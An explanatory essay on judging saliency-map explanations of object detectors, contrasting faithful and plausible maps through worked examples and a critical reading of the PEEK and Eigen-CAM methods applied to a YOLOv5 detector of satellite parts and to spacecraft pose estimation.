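# Judging saliency explanations of object detectors against the objects they are meant to find

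## What a saliency map of a detector claims, and two ways it can be right

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns the objects in it, each with a rectangular box, a label such as "dog" or "solar panel", and a score for how confident the model is. Current detectors are mostly deep neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a given box appeared. A popular way to explain the output is a saliency map, a heatmap over the image whose bright regions supposedly mattered most to it. Interest in such maps has grown quickly. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, count about 1,070 articles from 2022 that match both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection", and about 3,680 from 2024.

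A detector can learn to find dogs partly by the lawn around them. An accurate saliency map of that detector highlights the lawn, and a map that highlights only the dog gives the user a false belief about the model. Most people would still think the map on the lawn is broken, because they judge a saliency map by whether the bright region sits on the object.

### What a detector returns

*Taking a PEEK into YOLOv5 for Satellite Component Recognition* (Meni, Mahendrakar and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector trained to find the parts of satellites, so that small spacecraft could safely approach an unfamiliar one. One image in the paper shows a satellite with four boxes: two around solar panels, one around the body and one around the antenna. For each box, the detector gives the coordinates of the centre, the width and height, a label (solar, body, antenna or thruster) and a confidence score.

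Detectors build that score in different ways. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents a detection as a vector containing the corners of the box, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 (the probability that the box contains an object of any class), and a probability for each class. YOLOv3, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass, produces all three. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, has no objectness score, so its confidence comes from the class probabilities.

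To check a detector's box, a person draws a box around the object, called the object annotation. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotation around a solar panel is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so the IoU is about 0.67. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, so with the right label this one passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.75.

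Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes a detector's performance over a whole test set. Suppose the test images contain two solar panels, and the detector returns three "solar" boxes with confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, of which the 0.6 box is wrong. If the user keeps only boxes above 0.8, precision (the share of returned boxes that are correct) is 1 and recall (the share of real panels found) is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 adds the wrong box, and precision falls to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, recall reaches 1 and precision is 0.67. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. If average precision is 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 for the body, antenna and thruster classes, the mAP is the mean over all four classes, about 0.68.

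mAP does not measure why a detector finds an object. A detector might find panels partly by the black sky around them, and it would still have a high mAP on every test set in which panels are surrounded by black sky. The sky would be a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not part of the object. Saliency maps are supposed to expose such shortcuts.

### Why a detector is harder to explain than a classifier

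An image classifier gives one set of class scores for the whole picture, so a user only has to pick a class to explain. The satellite image has four detections, and different regions may have mattered to each. A saliency map of a detector therefore needs a target detection, the one predicted box and label that it explains. In *ODAM*, Zhao and Chan (2023) show that when a method built for classifiers was used to make a map for one person in a photograph of several people, the map highlighted all of them.

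A box also has a position, which can depend on different pixels from the label. Zhao and Chan made separate maps for the class score and for each of the four box coordinates. In the examples they examined, the class-score maps concentrated on the middle of the object and the coordinate maps on its outer extent. The antenna's single box would thus need five maps, or a rule for merging them, such as Zhao and Chan's rule of taking the highest value at each point.

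The target must also be matched to a box in the altered image. A detector generates many overlapping candidate boxes, then discards the weak ones and the near-duplicates before it returns its short list. Covering part of the image changes the candidates: the antenna's box may shift by ten pixels, lose half its confidence or be relabelled "thruster". Petsiuk and colleagues compare the target with every new candidate. They multiply the IoU of the two boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and the candidate's objectness, and they keep the best score. A candidate with values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.43. Because the values are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong label scores low.

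### Three families of saliency map

Gradient methods measure how steeply the chosen score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives this slope for every pixel, so the maps take little compute. But the slope describes only small changes, so it can be badly misleading about how much an input matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, gives an example with a single input, f(x) = 1 − e<sup>−5x</sup>. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, and the input accounts for all of that rise. At x = 1, the curve has flattened and its slope is only about 0.034, which makes the input look nearly irrelevant. A detector that is already very sure it has found a solar panel may be on a similarly flat part of its curve. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the slope along the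 whole path from 0 to 1 and recovers the full 0.993, but someone has to choose the starting point. For an image, the starting point is a "blank" picture, and the map depends on which one is chosen.

Activation methods start from inside the network. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that run high where the filter's pattern occurs; Meni and colleagues show one filter in their detector that picks out the horizontal lines on solar panels. Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this family, gives each feature map a weight and adds the weighted feature maps together:

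$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

Here *y* is the score to be explained, *F<sup>k</sup>* is the *k*-th feature map with *H* × *W* entries, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The averaging in the first formula explains why everyone in the photograph lit up. It discards the gradient's location in the grid, so a feature map that helped detect one person gets the same weight over all the others. ODAM, Zhao and Chan's own method, instead keeps a smoothed weight for every location. Its maps stay much closer to one detection and take about 2 milliseconds each. Eigen-CAM uses no gradients and displays the main pattern shared by a layer's feature maps. It needs no target detection, so it cannot explain the antenna's box separately from the body's.

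Covering methods change the image without using the inside of the network. D-RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, typically makes 5,000 copies of the image with random patches blacked out, runs the detector on each copy, and scores how much of the target detection survived. The saliency map is the sum of the 5,000 masks, each weighted by its score, so a region is bright if the detection tends to survive when that region is visible. D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of explanations for conservation monitoring, includes a variant that searches for the smallest edit that makes the detection fail by lowering its confidence below a threshold.

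Covering parts of the image comes closest to an experiment, because someone changes the image and records whether the detection changes. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to gradient and activation maps because these do not directly measure the causal relation between a region and the output. But covering also has a weakness, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* discusses too. A photograph full of black patches resembles nothing in the training data, so the detector's confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone.

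### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map of any family amounts to a claim that some regions mattered more to a detection than others. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two standards for such claims about language models. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. For a detector, a faithful map marks what the detection depended on, and a plausible map marks what a person expects, usually the object. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes the common way to measure plausibility, which is to count how many of the important pixels fall inside a region that people drew around the object.

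Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human opinion of an explanation nor human-made labels. People who could tell by looking whether a map is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. Labels record what the model should have used.

The two standards come apart as follows.

| | Map marks the object | Map marks the background |
|---|---|---|
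| **Detector relies on the object** | faithful and plausible | unfaithful and implausible |
| **Detector relies on the background** | plausible but unfaithful | faithful but implausible |

If a detector recognises kitchen sinks by the basin, a saliency map that highlights the basin is both faithful and plausible, and its user trusts the detector for a good reason. A map that highlights the wall tiles is neither faithful nor plausible. The saliency method has failed, and the likely harm is that someone blames a sound detector.

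Now suppose that the detector relies on the tap, but the annotators left the tap outside the box. A map that highlights the basin looks right but misrepresents what the detector uses. A user who sees it will expect the detector to find a sink whose tap is out of view, and it may not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this case, where a map matches the annotation perfectly but is unfaithful because the model relies on something outside the box. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

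The remaining case is the map that highlights the tap. It looks like a mistake and scores badly against the annotation, but it is correct about what the detector relies on. Petsiuk and colleagues found something similar when they averaged their D-RISE maps over all the sinks that a detector had found in a large collection of photographs. The region above the box was bright, and they realised only then that the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. D-RISE works by covering parts of the image, so this is decent evidence that the detector relies on the tap, although an average does not show how painting out the tap would affect the detection of any particular sink.

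Real detectors seldom fit one row cleanly, since most presumably use both the object and some of its context. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. The table still shows that grading a map by its overlap with the object doesn't tell users which row applies, which is what they want to know, because the grade depends only on the column.

An object annotation marks where the object is. A saliency map's agreement with it can be informative about the model when the detector uses the object and nothing else. Petsiuk and colleagues state that scores of this type rest on that assumption, but users are usually trying to find out whether it holds. A false detection also has no object to compare the map with. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) computes its plausibility scores only on the detections that best match an annotated box. It reports faithfulness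 separately, using deletion and insertion, which remove or restore the pixels that a map ranks highest.

A map's overlap with the object can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a classifier of brain tumours on MRI scans in two ways, one of which rewarded Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. That training raised the share of the map's brightness inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%. On the faithfulness tests, it scored better than the other training on insertion (0.78 against 0.73, higher being better), worse on deletion (0.41 against 0.36, lower being better), and the same on a third test (0.57). These small differences come from a single random seed, so they hardly show that faithfulness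 stayed the same, but they don't support treating better overlap as better faithfulness. That inference is riskier still on this data set, because earlier work had shown that the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour.

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) tested maps of human attention as if they were saliency maps of two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. In most cases the human maps were more faithful than those from existing saliency methods, although the participants knew nothing about how the models worked. The study suggests that these detectors may use much the same parts of an image as people do. With image classifiers, however, the human maps were less faithful than the computed ones. So agreement with people can carry information about a model, but how much varies with the model and the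 task, and a separate test of faithfulness was needed to show this.

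## The Earth behind the satellite

The satellite detector described earlier comes from Meni and colleagues, who want to send small spacecraft to satellites that were not designed for such visits. They note that low Earth orbit is crowded with working satellites, dead ones and fragments from missile tests. Servicing old satellites so that they last longer would slow the build-up. Northrop Grumman has already serviced two, but in each case a single spacecraft approached a target whose design its operators knew. The greatest collision risk comes from large, uncooperative objects whose structure is not well known. Sending a crew to one is dangerous, and communication delays rule out steering the final approach from the ground. The group therefore proposes a swarm of small "chaser" satellites that guide themselves.

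A chaser spacecraft has to tell the parts of its target satellite apart. In the group's earlier simulations, the guidance software treated the satellite's body as attractive and its fragile solar panels and antennas as repulsive, so the chaser steered around them to dock with the body. The chaser could collide with a panel that the detector missed, and it would be pushed off a safe path if the detector reported a panel that wasn't there.

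The group chose YOLOv5s, a small single-pass detector. In earlier work, a version of YOLOv5 ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a plug-in accelerator. The group collected 1,231 images of spacecraft. Most came from a spacecraft simulation program and the video game *Kerbal Space Program*, and others were renderings of NASA's 3D models. They used 60% of the images (about 740) for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. On the test images, the detector reached an mAP of 0.587 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

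That score leaves room for many mistakes, even on images much like the training images. The Earth could cause some of them. If the Earth was behind most of the large solar panels in the training images, the detector may have learned to use it as a shortcut, and might miss the panels of a satellite in front of black space. Meni and colleagues wanted a saliency map that would expose such shortcuts, so they invented one, called PEEK, and compared it with an existing method, Eigen-CAM.

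### Eigen-CAM: the main pattern in a layer

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin introduced Eigen-CAM in *Eigen-CAM* (2020) for image classifiers. The method takes all the feature maps of one layer and arranges them as a matrix *O*, with a row for each position in the grid and a column for each feature map. Each entry records how strongly one filter responded at one place. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, then splits the matrix into three factors, and the saliency map comes from the first column of *V*:

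$$O = U\Sigma V^{T}, \qquad L_{\text{Eigen-CAM}} = O\,V_1$$

*V*<sub>1</sub> is a list of weights, one for each feature map. Eigen-CAM displays the weighted sum of the feature maps. Of all lists of weights whose squares add up to 1, *V*<sub>1</sub> makes this combined map the most active, as measured by the sum of its squared values over all positions.

This favours large objects, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has only two feature maps. Filter A responds to the grid lines on solar panels, and filter B responds to large bright surfaces. The satellite's panel covers two positions, where A has the value 3 and B has 0. The Earth covers eight positions, where A has 0 and B has 2. Everywhere else is black sky, and both are 0. The squared values add up to 2 × 9 = 18 for A and 8 × 4 = 32 for B, so all the weight goes to B. The finished map has the value 2 on the Earth and 0 on the panel.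 It highlights the Earth because the Earth covers more positions, even though the panel produced the stronger response at any single position.

The formula contains no class, box or confidence score. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this as an advantage, because a map that doesn't depend on the network's final answer stays usable when that answer is wrong. They justify this by assuming that training makes a network preserve the features relevant to its task and smooth out the rest, so whatever dominates a late layer must be relevant. Practitioners seem to like the results. The PyPI description of *grad cam*, a software package that implements many such methods, lists Eigen-CAM with the comment "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results".

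The original paper mostly tests how well the maps find objects. It counts how often a box derived from the map fails to match the annotation, across the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With the network VGG-16, Eigen-CAM failed on 47.7% of images and the best rival on 55.2%. With ResNet-101, Eigen-CAM failed on 55.3%, while CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, failed on 48.3%. These are plausibility scores, which measure whether the layer's dominant pattern sits on the object. That is useful for someone who wants boxes with little effort.

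Two other results in the same paper tell us more about explanation. VGG-16 labelled one photograph "dogsled" with a probability of 0.54, against 0.13 for "collie", and Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie. The paper presents this as a success because other methods failed to find the dog. But a user who asks why the network answered "dogsled" learns nothing from a map of the collie. The authors also changed the network's answer by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. Grad-CAM's maps changed with the answer, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical. The authors call this robustness and infer that the noise mainly disturbed the network's last layers, where the decision happens. That may well be right, though the paper shows only two such pictures. If so, a map computed before those layers cannot explain why the two answers differ.

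The problem gets worse when an image contains several objects. *CAManim* (2023), which animates such maps layer by layer, used Eigen-CAM to explain the class "cat" in a picture of a cat and a dog, and the map highlighted the dog. The map also received a negative score on ROAD, a test that perturbs the highlighted pixels and measures the effect on the class score. A user can sometimes recover the cat by displaying the second main pattern instead of the first, but must already know where the cat is to choose the right one. Detectors are built for pictures with many objects. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) ran a version of Eigen-CAM made for YOLO on a photograph of a shelf of wine bottles, and the map showed nearly the whole image as "hot".

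### PEEK: adding up x ln x

The idea for PEEK (Probabilistic Explanations for Entropic Knowledge extraction) came from the group's earlier work on training. In *Entropy-based Guidance of Deep Neural Networks for Accelerated Convergence and Improved Performance*, Meni, White and colleagues (2023) used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to steer how a network learns. This led them to hypothesize that the entropy of a network's feature maps could also help explain its decisions.

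The calculation has two steps. PEEK first makes every value non-negative by adding to each feature map the size of its own lowest value. A feature map with the values −0.2, 0 and 1.8 becomes 0, 0.2 and 2. At each position (*i*, *j*) in the grid, PEEK then takes the shifted values *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>d</sub> from all *d* feature maps (the channels) and adds up *x* ln *x*:

$$x_k = L_{ijk} + \Big|\min_{i,j} L_{ijk}\Big|, \qquad P_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k \ln x_k$$

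The paper writes the second formula with two minus signs, which cancel. A value of 0 contributes 0, and values between 0 and 1 contribute negative amounts, never lower than about −0.37. Above 1, the contribution rises faster than the value. For example, 2 gives 1.39, 4 gives 5.55 and 8 gives 16.64. The PEEK map is the resulting grid, stretched to the size of the image and laid over it.

Meni and colleagues describe the bright areas as places of high entropy. Shannon entropy, the usual kind, applies to probabilities, which add up to 1. At each position, dividing each channel's value by the total *S* of all channels gives shares *p*<sub>k</sub>, and the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>. *H* is 0 if one channel holds all the activity and highest if the channels share it equally. For four channels, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. PEEK leaves out the division, which changes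 what it measures.

| Channel values at one position | Total activity *S* | Shannon entropy *H* | PEEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 5.55 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 1.39 | 5.55 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 0 | 16.64 |

The columns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the lowest and the highest possible entropy, and PEEK gives them the same score. Doubling (4, 0, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0, 0) leaves the entropy at 0 and triples the PEEK score. A line of algebra shows why. Since *x*<sub>k</sub> = *S p*<sub>k</sub>,

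$$P = \sum_k S p_k\,(\ln S + \ln p_k) = S\,(\ln S - H)$$

The score grows with total activity once *S* is large enough, and for a fixed total it falls as entropy rises. The columns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a total of 4, but the first has lower entropy and gets the higher score. So a bright spot on a PEEK map marks a place where some filters respond strongly. That could still be useful, but any support the hypothesis drew from research on entropy doesn't automatically carry over to this score.

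In the earlier toy layer, PEEK gives the panel 3 ln 3 = 3.30 and the Earth 2 ln 2 = 1.39. (The layer's values already have a minimum of 0, so the shift doesn't change them.) The PEEK map is therefore brightest at the panel, with a fainter Earth behind it, while the Eigen-CAM map, computed from the same values, shows only the Earth.

### What the two maps showed

Meni and colleagues compared the methods on a frame from a computer-generated video of a satellite with the Earth in view. YOLOv5 has modules numbered 0 to 24. Modules 0 to 9, the "backbone", extract features at larger and larger scales. Modules 10 to 23, the "neck", combine features from different scales, and module 24 predicts the boxes and labels. The researchers made saliency maps at five of these modules and described what they saw.

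| Module | Eigen-CAM | PEEK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (backbone) | edges, especially the satellite's | edges, especially the satellite's |
| 7 (backbone) | affected by the Earth, strongest values off the satellite | affected by the Earth, strongest values only on the satellite |
| 16 and 19 (neck) | mostly the borders of the image, little on the satellite | some heat on the Earth and in empty space, strongest on the satellite |
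| 22 (neck) | still some heat on the areas around the detections | the places where the detector returned boxes |

The authors say that both maps mistakenly highlighted the Earth at module 7, but that PEEK did this much less overall. They also say that PEEK has "greater explanatory value" for object detection.

The case for PEEK here is reasonable. A saliency map that shows mostly the borders of the image is hard to use, and the borders seem an unlikely basis for finding an antenna. PEEK's maps also change through the network in a way that makes sense for a working detector. They show edges at the start, then the satellite along with some background, and near the end the places where the boxes appear. An engineer could use such a sequence to see where in the network a part of the satellite stops standing out from its surroundings. The paper reports observations of this sort on a laboratory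 image, where the panels, body and antenna blur together at module 5 and separate again after the next block.

PEEK is also much faster than Eigen-CAM. In ten runs of each method on the same input, covering all the layers of the network, PEEK took between a hundredth and a thousandth of the time. It makes one pass through the numbers in a layer, while Eigen-CAM has to decompose a large matrix. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), which timed several methods on an image classifier, reports about 79 milliseconds for an Eigen-CAM map and 52 for a Grad-CAM map. If the same ratio between PEEK and Eigen-CAM held there, a PEEK map would take between 0.08 and 0.8 milliseconds. Video at 30 frames per second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame, so a computer with those timings could make PEEK maps of live video but not Eigen-CAM maps. Whatever the maps turn out to mean, this speed would be a serious advantage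 on the weak computers of small spacecraft.

The conclusion about explanatory value has weaker support. The paper compares the maps by eye on this one synthetic frame, without scoring them or measuring how the detector's output depends on the Earth. Heatmaps can also be misread by eye. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing classifiers of colonoscopy images, warns that a translucent rainbow-coloured map laid over a colour photograph can make weak or widespread activity difficult to distinguish. The formula used to compute a map also affects how bright the Earth appears. In the toy layer, the filter's response to the Earth is 67% as strong as its response to the panel, but on the PEEK map the Earth is only 42% as bright as the panel. Squaring the raw responses would reduce the Earth's relative brightness to 44%, and cubing them would reduce it to 30%. Each of these operations yields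 a map with less "distraction" without adding any information about the detector.

Calling the heat on the Earth a "distraction" assumes that the detector ought to be using the satellite and that the heat is an error in the map, or at least a mistake by the network. Kelly and colleagues made the same assumption when they scored Eigen-CAM on YOLO by counting the hot pixels outside the predicted boxes. They called it "non-controversial" that a good explanation lies inside the box, because the box contains everything needed to classify the object. That may be true for a person or an ideal detector, but a real detector may still use what lies outside the box. Their own method reveals only pixels within the box when it builds an explanation, so it would return a piece of panel even for a detector that used the Earth to find panels. Counting hot pixels outside the boxes would rank the Earth frame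 the way Meni and colleagues did, whether or not the Earth affected the detection.

### Activity in a layer and influence on a box

Both methods measure activity, meaning how strongly the filters of a layer respond at each place. A user who wants an explanation of a detection needs to know about influence, meaning how much the detection would change if the response at that place were different. If *F* stands for the layer's feature maps and *y* for the confidence of one box, the influence of a region *R* is

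$$I_R = y(F) - y(F \text{ with the responses in } R \text{ replaced})$$

with a neutral value such as zero as the replacement. Activity depends only on *F*. Influence also depends on *y*, which includes every later weight in the network.

Suppose that two detectors share the toy layer, differ only in what comes after it, and return the same box for the solar panel. The first computes its confidence as 0.3 times filter A's response on the panel, which gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The second uses 0.2 times that response plus 0.15 times filter B's response on the Earth, which gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Eigen-CAM and PEEK each produce the same map for both detectors, because neither method uses the weights that differ. But if the Earth's responses drop to zero, the first detector's confidence stays at 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.6. An operator who accepts only boxes above 0.7 would then miss the panel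 with the second detector whenever the satellite passed in front of black sky, and could not have predicted this from either map.

Some activation methods do read them. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes Ablation-CAM, which switches off one feature map at a time and uses the change in the score as that map's weight. For the first toy detector, it would give filter A a weight of 0.9 and filter B a weight of 0, and the Earth would be dark. For the second, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.3, and the Earth would show up faintly. The paper notes that Eigen-CAM, by contrast, does not reflect contributions to the class prediction. *DetDSHAP* (2025) proposes a way to compute contribution scores for YOLOv5's predictions, though it is intended for drones rather than satellites.

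PEEK, like Eigen-CAM, takes no target detection as input, so the maps cannot show which box the Earth influenced, if any. They would look the same whether it influenced the antenna's box or only the body's. Strong responses on the Earth might also help the detector recognise it as background and avoid returning false boxes there. If so, it would be wrong to call the heat on the Earth a distraction.

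A dark Earth on the map wouldn't prove that the detector ignores the Earth, either. By module 7, YOLOv5 has halved the grid five times, so each cell stands for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and its value depends on a much wider area around that patch. Information from the Earth's pixels can end up in the cells on the satellite. A filter that responds to "panel with a bright curved edge beside it" would be active at the panel's position, and PEEK would show this as heat on the panel. This weakens the strongest evidence for PEEK, the maps at module 22. Heat where the boxes appear is almost what one would expect of any detector at that stage, including one that uses the background, because the network has to gather its evidence near the box it is about to draw.

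In their account of Eigen-CAM, Meni and colleagues repeat the assumption that training smooths out irrelevant features. I don't see how any version of this assumption could justify their reading of the frame, which discounts the heat on the Earth but trusts the heat on the satellite. If only relevant features survive training, then the strong responses to the Earth at module 7 were relevant to something the detector does, and Eigen-CAM correctly displayed them. If irrelevant features can survive, then heat on the satellite doesn't prove relevance, whether it appears in Eigen-CAM's maps or PEEK's.

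The group's later work contains evidence on both sides. In her doctoral dissertation, *Decoding Neural Networks*, Meni (2024) used PEEK to decide which layers of a network to remove. Pruning the layers whose PEEK values varied little did not reduce accuracy. This tests influence, because she removed the layers and measured the result, and it suggests that PEEK values are not arbitrary. But the test concerns whole layers and overall accuracy. A layer can be important to a detector even if a bright region inside it has no effect on a particular box.

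However, one of PEEK's inventors has claimed, as White reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article for his university's magazine, that PEEK can often reveal the correct output from a network's inner workings even when the network fails to produce it. The group hopes to use this as a fail-safe that catches errors as they happen. If this works, a map that highlights an antenna the detector missed could prevent a spacecraft collision. But in such cases the highlighted region did not lead to a detection. The better PEEK is at showing what the detector should have found, the less its maps can be taken as a record of why the detector returned what it did.

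Other researchers now check such maps against the detector's output. *EIVE* (2026), which explains individual detections of a newer family of detectors, uses deletion and insertion tests to measure changes in both the class score and the position of the box. In *endoExplain*, however, deleting random regions also lowered the classifier's score. For images with high scores, it lowered the score more than deleting the regions highlighted by any of the maps did. A drop in confidence after covering the Earth would therefore be weak evidence that the detector relies on it, unless covering an equally large area of empty sky had a smaller effect.

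The published frame can't show which map is the better explanation, because that depends on whether the detector used the Earth. If it did, PEEK's map is worse, since it plays down what an engineer needs to see. The engineer would look at module 22, find the heat where the boxes are, and approve the detector for an approach against black space. Eigen-CAM would have given a useful warning, but only by luck, because it would have highlighted a large, bright Earth whether or not the detector used it.

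Suppose instead that the Earth did not affect the detector's output. PEEK's map would then fit the detector better, and an engineer who trusted Eigen-CAM might waste weeks collecting images with other backgrounds. "Distraction" would still be the wrong word, because it would describe responses in a middle layer that the later layers discarded before the detector produced any box. Painting out the Earth and running the detector again would show whether the Earth affects its output. This detector is unusually well suited to that test because the group put black cut-out boxes into its training images, so an image with a covered region would differ less from what it was trained on than it would for most detectors.

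## A false solar panel in the laboratory, and how to test its cause

Meni and colleagues also tested their detector on a real satellite mock-up that it had not been trained on. They filmed the mock-up at the Florida Institute of Technology, in a room with its walls, floor, ceiling and windows covered in black paint and curtains. A daylight-coloured LED panel stood in for the Sun. The mock-up turned at 1.5 degrees per second for three minutes, or three quarters of a full turn. They annotated the mock-up's two solar panels, body, antenna and thruster in 1,800 frames. On these frames the detector reached an mAP of 0.377, down from 0.587 on the earlier test images.

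Some of the errors behind that drop may be weaknesses the detector would still have in orbit, and others may come from the laboratory. The paper lists separating "true risks" from "artifacts of the experimental environment" as one of its contributions, and its main example is a single frame with a false solar panel.

### The table in the corner

In this frame, the detector found a solar panel and the antenna, missed the body, and returned another "solar" box at the far right, away from the satellite. The researchers made PEEK maps, which are bright where a layer's filters respond strongly, for several layers. At modules 7, 16 and 19, the maps showed bright areas on the satellite, clear circles and squares around it, and a patch at the far right. These extra shapes were hard to see in the dark frame. When the researchers brightened it, they found air vents, a camera, a door frame and, in the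 far right corner, a table. Eigen-CAM's maps were much less useful. They highlighted the satellite and the edges of the frame at module 16, and showed little that the researchers could interpret at the other modules.

The maps showed that the room was not as dark as the group had believed, and that the detector's middle layers were responding to real things in it. That matters to anyone who uses these frames to predict how the detector will behave against black space. The maps also led the researchers to the vents, the camera and the door frame, which they might otherwise have missed, since the paper mentions no false boxes there. They were less useful for finding the table, because the false box already marked the spot, and brightening that corner of the frame would have revealed the table without them.

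Meni and colleagues go further and say the finding shows PEEK's ability to "explain errors". The table does seem a likely cause, since tabletops and solar panels are both flat rectangles. But the vents, the camera and the door frame also lit up on the maps, and the detector didn't label them as solar panels. So a strong response in the middle layers is not enough to produce a false box. Something else must set the table apart, perhaps its shape, its lighting or its position near the edge of the frame. The satellite could also have contributed, because a detector that has learned to associate satellites with panels on both sides might accept a faint rectangle beside a satellite but reject it in an empty room.

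These explanations predict different results if someone changes the room:

- If the table is necessary, the false panel should disappear when someone takes the table away and films again.
- If its position matters, the false panel should disappear when the table moves to another part of the frame.
- If the satellite contributes, the false panel should disappear, or lose confidence, when the table stays and the satellite goes.

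The paper reports no rerun without the table, but the existing 1,800 frames allow a partial test, assuming the camera and table stayed in place while the satellite turned. If the false panel appeared and disappeared during the turn, the table can't have been the whole cause.

The answer affects what the engineers should do next. If the detector makes this mistake only with furniture, clearing the room is enough, because a chaser spacecraft will not encounter furniture in orbit. If it mistakes any faint rectangle near a satellite for a solar panel, drifting debris could also cause a false detection, and clearing the room would hide that danger.

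The group explains the missed body in a similar way. The PEEK values at modules 19 and 22 were weak on the parts of the body around the antenna, and the group concludes that the detector was focusing only on the antenna. The weak values fit a missed detection, but they don't show that the antenna caused it. To test that, someone could take the antenna off the mock-up, or paint it out of the frame, and see whether the detector then finds the body.

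### Errors of 180 degrees

Hogan, Rondao and colleagues (2021) also infer a cause from a saliency map, made with Grad-CAM, in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft*. Their network estimates the direction from which a camera is viewing a known satellite, choosing among 36 steps of azimuth (the angle around the satellite) and 18 steps of elevation. It is not an object detector. They trained it on computer-generated images in visible light and tested it on a quarter-scale replica of Jason-1, a retired oceanography satellite, which they filmed with a thermal camera and an ordinary camera side by side.

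About 10% of the predictions on the thermal images were off by 180 degrees, as if the network had mistaken the front of the satellite for the back. Hogan and colleagues "speculate" that the satellite's symmetry was to blame. They compared the Grad-CAM maps of two consecutive thermal frames. The network got the first frame right, and the map highlighted the central body, mostly near the top. It got the second wrong by 180 degrees, and the highlighted area had spread to the solar panels. Because the panels are symmetrical, they take this change as support for their speculation.

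The two maps fit that account, but they also fit others. For example, some detail on the body may have become hard to make out in the second frame, so the network relied on the panels instead. The loss of that detail would then have caused the error, and the high saliency on the panels would be a side effect.

The paper also offers a second explanation. Thermal images don't show the pattern on the front of the panels, but they do show the warm supports behind them. A saliency map for the ordinary photograph taken at the same moment as the bad thermal frame highlighted the surface of the panels. The paper infers that the network looks for the pattern and is at a disadvantage without it, and concludes that the texture of the panels is the source of the failures.

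The two accounts are compatible, since the pattern might help the network tell front from back where the shape alone isn't enough. But if the missing pattern were a serious handicap, the network should do much worse on thermal images than on ordinary ones. The mean error was 19.3 degrees on the thermal images and 18.2 on the ordinary ones, and the medians were 10.8 and 10.2. That counts somewhat against the second account, although the averages could be similar even if the number of 180-degree errors differed.

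Evidence that doesn't depend on heatmaps shows that symmetry can produce this type of error. In *Deep Learning for Spacecraft Pose Estimation from Photorealistic Rendering*, Proença and Gao (2019) trained a network on images of a symmetrical marker whose appearance fits two different orientations. The network learned to give weight to both, and the better of its two candidate answers was often correct. Testing whether symmetry caused the Jason-1 errors would require changing the panels. For example, researchers could stick a warm strip to one panel so that front and back no longer look alike in the thermal camera, then count the 180-degree errors again. Painting the missing pattern onto the thermal images would test the other explanation.

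More recently, Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025) went beyond reading saliency maps in *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*. They froze the weights of a trained network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation, then trained a second network to draw images from which the first would recover the intended position and orientation. The drawings showed mostly the satellite's edges and asymmetrical parts, such as the antennas, against black. The first network was about as accurate on these drawings as on normal synthetic images.

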